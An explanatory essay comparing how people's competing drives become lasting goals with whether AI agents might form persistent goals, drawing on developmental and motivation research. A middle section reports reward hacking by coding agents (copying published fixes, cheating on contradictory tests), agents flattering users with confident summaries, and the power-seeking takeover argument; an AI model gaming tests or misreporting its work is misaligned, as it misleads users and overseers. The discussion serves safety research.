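# How People Turn Competing Drives into Lasting Goals, and Whether AI Agents Do Anything Similar

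## What are drives, goals and coherence, and why compare people with AI agents?

Psychologists who study motivation and personality have long asked how people come to have lasting goals. Infants act on competing appetites, such as hunger, tiredness and the wish for company. Adults still have these appetites, but many also stay committed to a career, a faith or a cause for decades.

Researchers in AI safety, who work on preventing harm from AI systems, ask whether AI agents could develop lasting goals that nobody intended. These agents are systems that act in the world with limited human oversight. Developers train them on many narrow tasks, and when they go wrong, the failures often look unrelated. But if a child's scattered wants can grow into a vocation, perhaps an agent's scattered tendencies can grow into a settled goal. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists use "goal", "value"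 and "coherence" to mean different things, so these words need to be defined before people and agents can be compared.

### Drives, goals, values and projects

Take a first-year university student who wants sleep, praise, money and to become a doctor.

Her desire for sleep is a drive, a recurring push towards one kind of satisfaction. Psychologists often use the term more narrowly. *Drive States*, a chapter by Bhatia and Loewenstein in the online textbook Noba, reserves it for feelings that push an organism towards things generally good for its survival and reproduction, such as exhaustion, hunger, thirst and fear. Most drive states work somewhat like a thermostat. The body has a set point, departures from it feel bad, and whatever restores it feels good. This is why drives recur, and why the student who sleeps well tonight will be tired again tomorrow. Strong drives also pull attention towards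 the present. In one experiment the chapter describes, heroin users who were craving the drug became more impatient about money as well as about heroin. The student's tiredness competes with her chemistry revision for an hour of the evening. If exhaustion works like craving, it also makes the exam in June matter less to her.

The narrow definition excludes the urge to seek praise, because praise corrects no bodily deficit. In *The psychology of ultimate values*, Rigoli (2021) groups social esteem with food and drink as experiences that people find rewarding without learning to do so. The urge to seek esteem recurs and aims at one kind of satisfaction, so it is a drive in the broad sense.

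Nobody is born wanting money. Rigoli points to experiments in which animals learn to associate a token with food and then work for the token, even when the work never leads to food. He takes this as evidence of a general tendency to turn means into ends. The student may take a weekend job to cover the rent and, a year later, care about her bank balance for its own sake.

A goal is an outcome that a person or system acts to bring about. Goals range from eight hours of sleep tonight to a pass in chemistry to a medical licence. Noba's *Motives and Goals* instead defines a goal as a person's idea of how they would like things to turn out. The first definition leaves open whether a computer program must have ideas to have goals.

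A value is broader than most goals. For Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, values are desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles. Honesty is his kind of example, since it can matter at work, in sport and among friends. If the student values helping people, she can use that as a standard for judging a job, a friend or a government. (In reinforcement learning, which comes up below, "value" has a technical meaning instead: the reward that a system can expect to collect from a given situation onwards.)

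A long-term project is a goal together with the organised series of actions that a person keeps up over months or years to pursue it, such as becoming a doctor. The definition in *Life projects* (2025), which builds on a review of 93 journal articles, adds that such a project forms a meaningful story about the future and can guide daily decisions. *Contextual Action Theory in Nursing Home Settings*, a paper on the lives of care-home residents, describes how short actions with a common purpose make up a project, and how projects can build into a "career" that takes up much of a life. Being a good parent is a career in this sense, though it is not a job.

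Rigoli has a formal proposal for how the top of this structure could grow out of the bottom. A person considers several candidate purposes and estimates how likely each is to be the right one, given that life turns out rewarding across the settings the person expects to face. The person adopts the likeliest candidate and pursues it everywhere, including in settings where another purpose would be more rewarding. His worked example is Alexander the Great choosing between conquest, philosophy and luxury. Conquest is the most likely, with a probability of 0.7. In the palace, drinking has a 0.6 chance of bringing reward and rallying the nobles only 0.4, but Alexander rallies the nobles because that serves conquest. The numbers are illustrative and the proposal is a theory, but it makes precise the idea that a purpose can start as a means to esteem and comfort and then persist independently of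 them. The student may have picked medicine because it promised admiration and a secure income, but she still goes to the library on evenings when it brings neither.

### Three senses of coherence

Calling someone's goals coherent can mean three things, and a person can have any one of them without the other two.

Choice consistency means that a person's choices do not contradict one another. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, uses this sense of coherence. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016), a paper about AI systems that would learn what people care about, describes the standard concept of a preference as a function that takes in the state of the person and of the world and returns a choice between options. If someone's preferences obey certain axioms, a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern lets economists treat all that person's choices as maximising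 a single score, called utility. One axiom rules out circular preferences. If the student prefers sleep to a paid shift, and the shift to revision, she cannot prefer revision to sleep.

Sotala notes that people break the axioms, and he describes a case where the problem is more than an inconsistent ranking of options. In "Less Is More", a test for young children, a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and so get two, even though they understand the rule. Judging only by their choices, they would seem to prefer having fewer treats.

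In another respect, choice consistency is an easy standard to meet. The function takes the person's state as an input, so a student who chooses to revise at noon and sleep at midnight is still consistent. If we describe her state in enough detail, almost any pattern of behaviour counts as consistent.

Goal fit means that goals help one another or serve the same higher goal. Researchers can measure it by asking people about their goals. *Study protocol for an adapted personal project analysis*, which concerns exercise and diet, describes a plan to have participants list three to eight current projects (people in earlier studies with no limit listed about six on average) and then ask them "how" and "why" about them. "How" questions lead to concrete actions, and "why" questions lead to larger aims. For example, a student might work weekends in a care home to save for medical school and get used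 to patients. She might also work in a bar until three in the morning on Thursday nights for the money, but that shift makes her miss Friday's lecture. The care home job fits her larger aim much better.

Persistence means keeping the same goal over time and across situations. Schwartz's definition of values includes at least persistence across situations. But Schwartz (2022) notes in *Understanding values* that people pursue competing values through different acts, at different times and in different settings. Adults also do not always keep the goals they settled on when young. Noba's *Self and Identity* describes people in midlife and beyond who give up old goals for new ones as their circumstances change.

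Three versions of the student show how much these can differ. In the first, she ranks sleep above money, money above praise and praise above study, and follows that ranking for a week, so her choices are consistent. But her goals conflict, because every extra hour in bed is an hour of lost wages. By the following week, she has a different ranking.

In the second version, she spends the autumn arranging her life around medicine: the care-home job, a study group whose members encourage each other, and early nights before laboratory days. In spring she switches to law and rearranges her life just as neatly. Her goals fit together at any given moment, but they don't last. On a free evening, when her choice affects neither career, she may still choose a film over a walk, a walk over a bath, and a bath over a film.

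In the third case, she has wanted to be a doctor since she was nine and still wants it at twenty-five. But she takes the bar shifts and misses the lectures, and when she has to choose between the same party and the same textbook in the same mood, she sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. Her goal persists even though her choices are inconsistent and half her other goals work against it.

An AI agent could also have one kind of coherence without the others. A model could answer a questionnaire about its preferences consistently and still have no aim that outlasts the conversation. Another could contradict itself from one attempt to the next while its actions, over thousands of attempts, tend steadily towards one outcome. We can therefore infer little about one kind of coherence from evidence about another.

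### How developers make a language-model agent

A language model acquires its abilities, and whatever tendencies come with them, through a very large number of small corrections during training. Nobody writes its goals into it line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains the underlying method, deep learning. A model consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection's strength is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, so that its performance improves.

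The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. The pretrained model can continue a medical textbook, a villain's speech or a half-finished computer program, each in its own style. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a model at this stage is not an optimiser, meaning a system that steers towards some outcome. Developers have to train it to act as one.

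Much of that further training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, some procedure gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers also connect the model to tools so that it can run commands, edit files and take many steps in a row, which makes it a language-model agent.

Reward comes from a check that somebody chose, and the check rarely matches what they wanted. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper on AI risk, attributes this mismatch to the lack of any precise statement of human values, which leads developers to reward stand-ins that can differ from what people care about. A proxy is something that was correlated with reward in training and that a system may come to pursue instead of what its developers intended.

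A coding agent might earn reward when its tests pass and when users approve of its work. Its developers want working software and well-informed users. Passing tests and user approval usually go with both, but code can pass a weak test and still fail in use, and a confident summary can please a user more than an accurate one.

The testing half of this example follows common practice. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement: the agent receives a copy of a software project and a description of a fault, and hidden tests decide whether it has repaired the fault. Such training scales well because it needs no human judgement. On hard problems, though, the researchers found that leading models tend to obtain the answer instead of working it out. Xiaomi's engineers met the same thing in early work on their own models. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) they describe agents that find a fix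 somebody has already published and build their repair from it, and they warn that training can reinforce the habit, so that scores rise while ability does not. (Their remedy included a second agent that searched the training tasks for leaks, and they kept closing gaps until it could find no more.)

The general name for this is reward hacking, and instilling good character beforehand does not reliably stop it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers gave an openly available model character training, which aims to instill stable values, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that left room for cheating. The model still cheated when given tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that only a cheat can pass.

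Such an agent might have the goal of passing tests, or it might only have a habit that certain tasks set off. A system with a goal finds other moves when the first one fails, whereas a habit repeats the same move. *Coding or Cheating?* has some evidence of flexibility, since some models escalate when an easy route to the answer is missing, though models differ a good deal in how far they go. The researchers regard the behaviour as a shortcut learned from training tasks with leaked answers, and on present evidence that is the safer reading.

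### The worry, and what the comparison can do

Hägele and colleagues ask whether very capable AI systems, when they fail, will steadily pursue misaligned goals, meaning goals their developers did not intend, or will be "a hot mess" and take actions that serve no goal. Many current failures look like the second kind, because a model that gives a wrong answer often gives a right one on a second try. Based on their measurements of models from 2025 and earlier, they expect accidents more than steady pursuit of misaligned goals.

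But a five-year-old is incoherent too. In the student, the liking for praise, the need for money and other drives became parts of a plan to practise medicine. Today's coding agent may copy a published fix in one task and flatter a user in another, with nothing connecting the two. The fear is that further training, or longer and more independent work, could combine such tendencies into a goal like "get good evaluations by whatever means", which the agent would then carry from task to task.

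Whether small proxies tend to grow into broad and lasting goals matters to a well-known argument for catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* sets out the argument, whose proponents expect people to deploy many misaligned agents soon and conclude that many intelligent agents would pursue their goals to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. A system that cared very slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned but be harmless. The argument requires far more dramatic misalignment, which sceptics doubt will appear. If small proxies do tend to grow, harmless misalignment could become dangerous; otherwise, someone who accepts the argument needs another explanation of how dangerous misalignment would arise. Whether AI systems have the ability to disempower humanity is a separate question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on evidence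 from before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time could not yet escape human control but were improving in relevant skills.

Human development can suggest where to look for such growth. For example, Rigoli's account of tokens suggests checking whether the coding agent still makes any effort to pass tests when passing them earns nothing and serves no user. Without the animal experiments, people might not think to check this.

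Sotala takes the comparison further and proposes that human values are concepts that abstract over situations where people received rewards, and that people come to value these concepts for their own sake. In support, he cites a game-playing program by the AI company DeepMind that learned to represent positions of similar worth close together, even when they looked different on screen. This shows that a trained program can group situations by their worth, but not that the program valued anything.

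Comparing people with AI agents can suggest a mechanism, but only experiments on an agent can show that the mechanism operates in it. The comparison is also imperfect because a person's drives come from the body and recur throughout life, as tiredness does every night, whereas developers choose an agent's rewards, which usually change its weights only during training. An agent could also develop stable goals without any of the mechanisms that keep people's goals stable. Some AI researchers expect that training alone could broaden a system's values.

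Psychologists credit four mechanisms in particular with turning competing drives into lasting goals. The first is inner speech, which the student uses to talk herself out of bed. The second is internalisation, in which a rule or value imposed by others becomes a person's own, as when her parents' insistence on hard work turns into her own standard. The third is planning, which lets her commit on Sunday to what she will do on Thursday, when she will be tired and the bar will be open. The fourth is the life story, her account of how she became who she is and where she is going, in which a childhood illness or an admired aunt may explain why she had to study medicine. Each has a possible counterpart in an AI agent: the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, the principles developers train into it, the plans it makes for long tasks, and the character it presents to its users.

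## Do people's goals become more coherent as they grow up?

People's goals become modestly more coherent in some respects as they grow up, but the evidence is much better for some senses of coherence than for others. Economists have tested choice consistency directly by giving children real choices. Psychologists studying goal fit rely mostly on adults' ratings of their own goals. Persistence is the hardest to study because researchers have to go back to the same people years later.

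### Choosing snacks at seven, eleven and twenty-one

Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001), in *GARP for Kids*, tested 31 second graders (about seven years old), 42 sixth graders (about eleven) and 55 undergraduates (about 21) in Oregon. On each of eleven pages, participants circled their favorite among three to seven bundles of juice boxes and small bags of potato chips. The experimenters then picked one page and gave the participant the bundle circled on it. Any page could be picked, so participants had a reason to answer honestly on all of them.

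The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) assumes that a child who takes one bundle when she could have had another likes the first at least as much. It rules out combinations of choices that contradict one another under this assumption. Choices on just two pages can violate it, as in this example:

| | Bundle she circles | Bundle she passes over |
|---|---|---|
| Page 1 | 3 juices, 2 bags of chips | 2 juices, 4 bags of chips |
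| Page 2 | 2 juices, 3 bags of chips | 4 juices, 2 bags of chips |

On page 1 she chooses three juices and two bags over two juices and four bags. The bundle she turns down is plainly better than her page 2 choice of two juices and three bags, so she must prefer her page 1 choice to her page 2 choice. On page 2 she turns down four juices and two bags, which is better than her page 1 choice, so she must also prefer her page 2 choice to her page 1 choice. These two preferences contradict each other.

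The argument assumes that more juice and more chips are always better. A child who wanted only two or three of each could make these choices without being confused. If the assumption holds, choices that obey the axiom are consistent with maximising utility.

On average, 4.3 of the seven-year-olds' eleven choices clashed with at least one of their other choices, compared with 2.1 for the eleven-year-olds and 2.0 for the undergraduates. Simulated participants who chose at random averaged between 8.3 and 8.9, depending on the method of simulation. About a quarter of the seven-year-olds had no clashes at all, compared with about 60% of the eleven-year-olds. The clashes were also mild. Harbaugh and colleagues calculated how much of a notional budget each person wasted through inconsistency, and even the seven-year-olds wasted only about 7%.

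On this test, children's choices become more consistent between ages seven and eleven, but not after that. It is less clear what improves, though it may partly be knowing what one likes. All participants could go back through the packet and change their answers. The seven-year-olds changed two on average, and their changes tended to remove violations, while older participants' changes did not. Arithmetic seems to matter little. Among the 37 eleven-year-olds with school mathematics scores, those with higher scores were slightly more consistent, but the difference could easily be chance in so small a group.

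The levelling-off after eleven may reflect an easy test. Harbaugh and colleagues describe an experiment by Reinhard Sippel in which 24 of 42 students violated the axiom when choosing among a wider range of goods. When James Andreoni and John Miller asked 142 students to divide money between themselves and someone else, only 9% violated it. The kind of choice apparently affects consistency at least as much as growing from eleven to twenty-one does.

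A person can pass the test without having the preferences it is meant to detect. Harbaugh and colleagues first tried to use economics graduate students and faculty as their adult benchmark. These participants knew the theory, and most of them chose the most lopsided bundle on each page, knowing that this guaranteed a pass. In interviews, they admitted to caring more about avoiding embarrassing violations than about getting the snacks they liked.

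Animals can make consistent choices too. In experiments that Harbaugh and colleagues summarise, rats and pigeons pressed levers for food. Researchers then raised the number of presses needed for one food and gave the animals a larger total budget of presses to compensate. After the change, 87% of the rats and 81% of the pigeons took less of that food. This is a weaker test than the one the children took, but it suggests that choices can be somewhat consistent without language, rules or plans. Children's choices are already fairly consistent years before most of them have anything like a vocation.

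The snack experiment took about nine minutes and involved no waiting and no risk. Harbaugh and colleagues say their result does not extend to choices over time or under uncertainty. Long-term projects depend on such choices. A student who wants to become a doctor can choose consistently between juice and chips and still go out on a night when she should be studying.

### Strivings that help or hinder one another

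Psychologists who measure how well people's goals fit together often ask them to list their personal strivings, the things they are typically trying to do. Kennon Sheldon and Tim Kasser used such lists in 1995, and *Components and Correlates of Personality Coherence in Action, Agency, and Authorship* (Fournier, Dong and colleagues, 2022) summarises their method. Participants rated how much each striving helped with each of the others. They also rated how much each one moved them towards broad values, and whether they pursued it by choice or under pressure. The aspiring doctor's care-home job would score high for helping her other goals, and her bar shifts would score low.

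These ratings tended to go together, and people with well-integrated goals also reported better health, more vitality and more engagement. But each person supplied both sets of answers, so a cheerful person might describe both their goals and their health too favorably.

A later experiment came closer to testing cause and effect. In 2002 Sheldon and colleagues randomly assigned students to a training programme about their goals for the semester or to a comparison group. Students whose goals were best integrated at the start reported the most progress by the end, but the training did not significantly affect what students achieved. Fournier and colleagues suggest that the training might have worked better on students who had chosen to take part. It is also possible that integration doesn't cause progress, and that some other trait, such as being organised, causes both.

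None of this shows whether goal fit rises with age. Sheldon and Kasser (2001), in *Getting Older, Getting Better?*, took up the question of age with 108 adults between 17 and 82 in Columbia, Missouri. Each participant wrote down at least ten strivings and rated how far they pursued each one for four kinds of reason:

- external: somebody else or the situation demanded it;
- introjected: they would feel guilty, ashamed or anxious otherwise;
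- identified: they freely endorsed it and valued it;
- intrinsic: they enjoyed it.

Sheldon and Kasser added up the ratings for the identified and intrinsic reasons and subtracted the ratings for the external and introjected ones. They also asked how much each striving helped the participant towards six possible futures. They called three of these futures intrinsic (accepting oneself, having close relationships and contributing to the community) and the other three extrinsic (money, good looks and fame).

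Older people gave more self-chosen reasons for their strivings. A participant about 19 years older than another (one standard deviation in this sample) scored on average about a quarter of a standard deviation higher (standardised coefficient .23). Age accounted for only about 5% of the differences between people. The difference was mostly that older participants were motivated less by guilt and more by endorsement of their strivings. They enjoyed their strivings no more than younger participants did, and felt about as much outside pressure.

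Older people also tended to have more intrinsic values (a coefficient of .27), but the trend reversed in the oldest group. On a scale where zero means an even balance between the two kinds of future, the average was 2.05 for the youngest group, 5.16 for people aged 40 to 59, and 3.73 for people aged 60 and over. Sheldon and Kasser suggest that the oldest participants may have been putting their energy into coping with physical decline or looking back over their lives.

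All this is weak evidence about goal fit. In 2001 Sheldon and Kasser dropped the question about whether strivings helped one another, so their measures concern why people pursue their goals and which values those goals serve. Someone can wholeheartedly endorse ten goals that get in each other's way, and someone whose ten strivings all served the aim of getting rich would score poorly on values despite having excellent goal fit. The qualities that rose with age were closer to internalisation than to goal fit.

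Sheldon and Kasser surveyed everyone once, so their older participants also belonged to earlier generations. They point out that students in the late 1990s had more acquisitive values than people who came of age in the 1960s, and in their survey a gap like that would look the same as an effect of growing up. When they left out each age group in turn, age still correlated with their combined measure of maturity, at .32 to .48. This makes it unlikely that one unusual generation produced the result, but it doesn't rule out a steady change from each generation to the next. The participants were also partly self-selected, since about half of the people phoned at random agreed to take part, and 63% of those returned the questionnaire.

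The evidence is mixed on whether older adults' goals conflict less. Fournier and colleagues cite Riediger and Freund (2008) and Gray and others (2017) for the view that adults in midlife have fewer but more consequential goal conflicts. For example, a twenty-year-old may have to choose between a party and an essay several times a week, while a fifty-year-old may have one conflict, between a demanding job and a parent who needs care, that lasts for years. If this is right, counting conflicts alone would make midlife look more harmonious than it feels.

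Fournier and colleagues asked the question that Sheldon and Kasser left out in 2001. They had 446 Americans between 40 and 65 list five everyday strivings and three for the rest of their lives, and rate how much success in each helped or harmed the others, from −2 (very harmful) to 2 (very helpful). The average was close to 1 for everyday strivings, for lifelong strivings, and for the effect of everyday strivings on lifelong ones. Most adults in midlife, then, say that their goals help one another somewhat. Without the same ratings from children or twenty-year-olds, it is hard to say how much of this came with age.

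### Keeping the same goals

Persistence is the kind of coherence that matters most to the worry about AI agents. Neither of these surveys measured it directly, because neither followed anyone over time, but they contain some clues.

Fournier and colleagues report, from a review of earlier research, that differences between people in traits such as sociability or emotional stability settle with age and reach a plateau between 50 and 70. Someone in that age range who is more outgoing than her friends will probably still be more outgoing than them ten years later. Adults also tend to become more conscientious and agreeable as they take on work, family and civic roles.

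But a trait is a way of behaving, and a conscientious person can be conscientious about one thing at twenty and another at fifty. Sheldon and Kasser note that personal goals are less stable than traits and often concern fairly short periods. The content of goals also changes with age in a familiar pattern. According to the research that Fournier and colleagues review, young adults' goals centre on education and intimacy, middle-aged adults' goals on financial security and caring for the next generation, and older adults' goals on health and leisure.

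Broad themes may last longer than particular goals. Two research assistants sorted all 1,080 strivings from the Missouri study by theme, using categories from the psychologist Erik Erikson, who described adulthood as a sequence of tasks. At every age, about three in ten of the strivings participants listed concerned close relationships, although Erikson assigned the task of finding intimacy to young adults and other tasks to later ages.

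Strivings to contribute to others or guide younger people, which Erikson called generativity, were more common among older participants, averaging 0.31 among the youngest and 1.46 among the oldest. The coefficient for age was .39, the largest of any theme. Sheldon and Kasser take the pattern to mean that once a mature concern appears in someone's life, it tends to stay. The particular striving may change while the theme remains, as when a person stops trying to be a good friend to her college roommate and starts trying to be a good friend to a neighbour. This is plausible, but comparing different people at different ages can't confirm it. The sixty-year-olds who cared about intimacy might not have cared about it at twenty.

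### Actor, agent and author

The personality psychologist Dan McAdams has proposed that people develop in three layers, each adding something the earlier ones lack. Fournier and colleagues describe his account and give rough ages.

From birth, a person is an actor. Babies already differ in temperament, and these differences develop into traits that other people recognise. By middle childhood, the person is also an agent. Younger children act with purposes too, but they don't yet see themselves and others as having beliefs and desires that explain what they do. In adolescence and early adulthood, the person also becomes an author, able to connect events into a life story. An aspiring doctor might have been a bold toddler, announced at nine that she would cure people, and at nineteen traced that announcement to a stay in hospital.

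If growing up made a person coherent as a whole, people who were coherent in one layer would tend to be coherent in the others. Fournier and colleagues tested this on their 446 adults. For the actor layer, they asked participants how they usually behaved with other people, how they behaved with the three people they spent most time with, and what they valued in dealing with others, and measured how closely the answers matched. For the agent layer, they used ratings of strivings like Sheldon and Kasser's. For the author layer, participants wrote about a high point, a low point and a turning point in their lives, and trained coders scored how clearly each story placed events in time and space, put them in order, and developed a theme.

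Measures within a layer correlated fairly well, averaging .56 for actor, .38 for agent and .64 for author (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Correlations between layers were much weaker. Actor coherence correlated at .21 with agent coherence and at .25 with author coherence. The .21 correlation means that how consistent people are in their manner accounts for only about 4% of the differences in how well their goals fit together. Agent and author coherence had no measurable relationship (−.02).

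In an earlier study of 391 undergraduates, Fournier and colleagues had found that measures of goals and measures of stories were mostly unrelated, and had suggested that a coherent agent might take time to mature into a coherent author. After the midlife study, they concluded that the healthy forms of coherence do seem to become more connected by middle age. That conclusion goes further than the data, because the positive correlations in the midlife study all involve the actor layer, which they had not measured in the undergraduates. Agent and author, the only two layers they measured at both ages, were essentially unrelated in both studies.

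The result implies that a person may tell a well-ordered life story while holding goals that clash, or tell a muddled story about goals that fit together. Stories may still affect goals. The coders scored how well participants told three memories, and a clumsily told story can still commit someone to a career in medicine.

Some of the separation may also come from the method. Participants rated their own strivings, while other people scored their stories, and measures that share a method tend to agree more than they should. There is a hint of this in the goal ratings. Strivings that people pursued under pressure, or that served money, looks and fame, formed a separate component. People who scored high on it tended to have more coherent goals otherwise, with a correlation of .35, although one would expect the opposite. Perhaps pressure and choice coexist in busy lives, and perhaps some people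 simply give high ratings to everything.

### What "integrated" amounts to

Almost all of this evidence is correlational, and most of the evidence about goals depends on self-report. For example, people with more integrated goals tend to report greater well-being. In the Missouri study, self-chosen reasons for goals correlated at .30 with a combined measure of mood and life satisfaction. Sheldon and Kasser also found that the positive association between age and happiness fell from .24 to .09 once they accounted for the maturity of people's goals, and they concluded that mature goals explain much of the benefit of age. But they measured age, goals and happiness at the same time, and contentment may instead make it easier for people to describe their goals as freely chosen.

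Adults also remain inconsistent in ways that the questionnaires barely measure. They reverse their preferences when a temptation is close, and they sometimes abandon projects they had arranged their lives around. Some conflicts even appear on people's lists as goals. For example, Sheldon and Kasser quote a woman who listed the striving "Balance my femininity with the demands of work". She had made an ongoing task of managing a conflict she had not resolved.

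An ordinary adult's goals, then, are fairly loosely integrated. In the Missouri study, about three in ten of a typical 40- to 59-year-old's strivings concerned close relationships, and about one in ten concerned contributing to others. Across all ages, roughly half of the strivings fell outside Erikson's themes and concerned careers, health, appearance, finances, moods and influence over other people. On average, the goals of the midlife adults whom Fournier and colleagues surveyed helped one another a little. These adults pursued their goals more by choice than under pressure, though they also reported a fair amount of pressure.

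These ratings don't require a top goal that all the others serve. Earning more may help someone look after her children, and keeping fit may help her do both, even if none of the three is her reason for pursuing the other two.

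## What does talking to oneself do for self-control, and does a model's written reasoning do the same?

Children's snack choices are about as consistent at eleven as at twenty-one. In the years before eleven, most children also switch from talking to themselves aloud to doing so silently, which is called inner speech. Lev Vygotsky, a Russian psychologist whose *Thought and Language* appeared in 1934, believed that this change gives people control over their own behaviour. Later experiments support part of his account, showing that inner speech helps people keep words and instructions in mind and helps children plan. It is much less clear whether inner speech helps anyone resist temptation, because the experiments mostly use puzzles, sums and lists of words.

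Many language models now write out reasoning before they answer. The text resembles a person's self-talk and helps models solve problems, but it can leave out what determined the answer.

### From a parent's instruction to a silent one

A three-year-old who keeps forcing jigsaw pieces together might finish the puzzle once her father tells her to find the corners first. Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for the range of tasks that a child can do with guidance but not yet alone.

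A month later she gets out the jigsaw when nobody is around and tells herself, out loud, to find the corners first. This is private speech, and in it she guides herself as her father guided her. Geva and Fernyhough (2019), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, explain Vygotsky's idea that children come to regulate themselves with the words that people use to regulate one another.

By about seven, she no longer needs to say the instruction aloud. It also gets shorter, perhaps just "corners", because she already knows what she is talking about. *The Emergence of Inner Speech and Its Measurement in Atypically Developing Children* (Vissers, Tomas and Law, 2020) separates two forms of silent self-talk. Expanded inner speech uses full sentences, as when someone rehearses a phone call. Condensed inner speech is fragmentary, spontaneous and largely unconscious. Adults use both. *Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day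 and Fernyhough, 2015), a review of the research, describes Fernyhough's proposal that people normally use the condensed form and return to full sentences when they are under stress or the task is hard.

Vygotsky thought that self-talk changes in structure and meaning as it becomes inner speech, while John B. Watson, a founder of behaviourism, thought it just gets quieter until nobody can hear it. Some evidence from brain damage fits Vygotsky's view better. Geva and Fernyhough report that some patients can barely speak but still have inner speech, while others speak well but have lost much of their inner speech. It would be odd for people to lose one and keep the other if inner speech were just silent ordinary speech.

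Observations of children broadly match Vygotsky's sequence. According to Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, private speech usually appears at two or three, is most common at around five, and then declines as whispering, muttering and other signs of inner speech increase. But the ages vary, and adults still talk to themselves aloud. Some evidence also supports the idea that self-talk comes from conversation. In one experiment, three- and four-year-olds trying a new sorting task commented aloud more when another person was in the room, although they mumbled to themselves about equally often either way.

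One objection is that inner speech can't depend entirely on private speech, because children can hold the sounds of words in mind from perhaps eighteen months, well before they talk to themselves. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough accept this but think it misses Vygotsky's point, which was about how children come to direct themselves with language. For example, a toddler who can keep the sound of "corners" in her head doesn't yet use the word to help her do a jigsaw.

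### How words could link Thursday night to June

The student who wants to be a doctor has a bar shift on Thursday and a chemistry exam in June. Her tiredness and need for money affect her directly on Thursday evening, but the exam can affect her only if she thinks of it. Talking to herself could help with this in several ways.

The student could name what is at stake. Vygotsky thought that words in inner speech pick up private associations beyond their public meaning. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough give the example of "interview", which can bring to mind worry, hope and the need to prepare as well as an appointment. "June" might carry similar associations for the student and make her care tonight about a distant exam.

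She could also silently repeat a rule, such as "no late shifts before lectures". A strong drive narrows attention to the present, and repeating the rule might keep it in mind until the urge passes.

And she could give herself an order, such as "go home", as her parents once did.

Vygotsky's theory makes all of these plausible, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Experiments support fairly well the idea that people use words to hold a rule in mind, but the evidence that people can control themselves by telling themselves what to do is weaker. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough cite work in which people responded faster when they named the thing in front of them, but not when they named the response they had to make, such as "stop" or "go".

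### What children's self-talk does for them

Private speech is easy to study because researchers can write it down. They commonly give a child a Tower of London puzzle, which involves moving rings between poles to match a pattern, and record what the child says. Children talk to themselves more when the puzzles are harder. *Private speech* (Liang, Tay and Dennis, 2026), which also tests a language model, describes a similar pattern within a single task, where people of any age tend to talk to themselves more while they are struggling and less as they improve. It also cites studies in which children who talked to themselves often persisted longer and did better on difficult tasks.

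These results suggest that self-talk helps, but they can't establish it. Children might talk because they are struggling, and children who are good with words might both talk more and solve more puzzles. Winsler and Naglieri found that among children aged five to seventeen, more talking aloud went with better performance only in the five-year-olds, although many older children still talked aloud.

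Training studies can give stronger evidence of cause and effect. Vissers and colleagues describe one in which children with developmental language disorder, which seriously impairs language learning, improved at planning and problem-solving after being trained to talk themselves through tasks. In other research, children with the disorder did worse on the Tower of London, a planning puzzle, than children with similar non-verbal IQs, and their self-talk was less internalised. The trained children may therefore have had more to gain than other children would.

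### Blocking inner speech

Researchers can't record inner speech directly, so they study it by interfering with it. In the usual method, called articulatory suppression, participants repeat something like the days of the week while doing another task, which occupies the speech system they would use to talk to themselves. Any second task can make the first one harder, so good experiments include a comparison in which people tap a foot or a spatial pattern instead.

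In one experiment, children solved fewer Tower of London puzzles when they had to keep talking, but not when they had to tap a foot. The loss was larger for children who normally talked to themselves more, which suggests that the talking task blocked self-talk they were using to solve the puzzles. This pattern appeared only when the experimenters told the children to plan ahead.

Adults appear to use inner speech mainly as a reminder. Emerson and Miyake had people alternate between kinds of arithmetic, such as adding and subtracting. Articulatory suppression increased the extra time that switching took, but less so when the page clearly showed which operation came next. Making the problems harder did not change the effect. In a follow-up, Miyake and colleagues cued people with either a full word, such as SHAPE, or its first letter. Suppression interfered with switching only when people saw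 just the letter and had to supply the rest themselves. These results suggest that inner speech would help the student on an evening when nothing around her brings the exam to mind, and would help less if she had a revision timetable on the wall.

Evidence that inner speech helps adults plan is mixed. One study found that adults needed more moves to solve a tower puzzle when articulatory suppression disrupted their inner speech. Another found no effect, and neither did a virtual-reality study in which people had to change a complicated plan halfway through. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough point out that tower puzzles are mainly visual and spatial. Children may talk their way through them because their visual memory is still weak.

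The method also has problems. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us* gives an example from research on whether people understand that someone else can hold a false belief. A verbal task disrupted people's performance and a non-verbal one did not, which seemed to show that this ability depends on language. When other researchers matched the two tasks better for difficulty, both were about equally disruptive. Experimenters also have people repeat very different things, as *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* describes, which makes studies hard to compare.

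The bigger limitation for understanding lasting goals is that participants in these experiments had nothing to resist. They could lose track of a rule, such as whether to add or subtract, but the student at the bar may remember her rule and break it anyway.

### People who report little inner speech

If self-control required inner speech, people without it should struggle to direct their own behaviour. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) tested a version of this in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*. They recruited 47 people with high scores and 46 with low scores from 1,037 who had already answered a questionnaire about how they think, which asked, for example, whether they think about problems as a conversation with themselves. Both groups did four tasks.

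Two tasks showed a difference:

- Remembering words. Participants saw five words one at a time and typed them in order. On ordinary lists, the group with more inner speech put an average of 4.19 words in the right place, compared with 3.69 for the group with less.
- Judging rhymes. Participants saw two pictures and decided whether the names rhymed. When the rhyming names had different spellings, like "drawer" and "door", the group with more inner speech was right 84% of the time and the group with less 78%.

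In the other two tasks, the two groups were about equally good at alternating between adding 3 and subtracting 3, even when they had to remember which came next, and about equally quick to notice that two silhouettes of the same kind of animal were different pictures.

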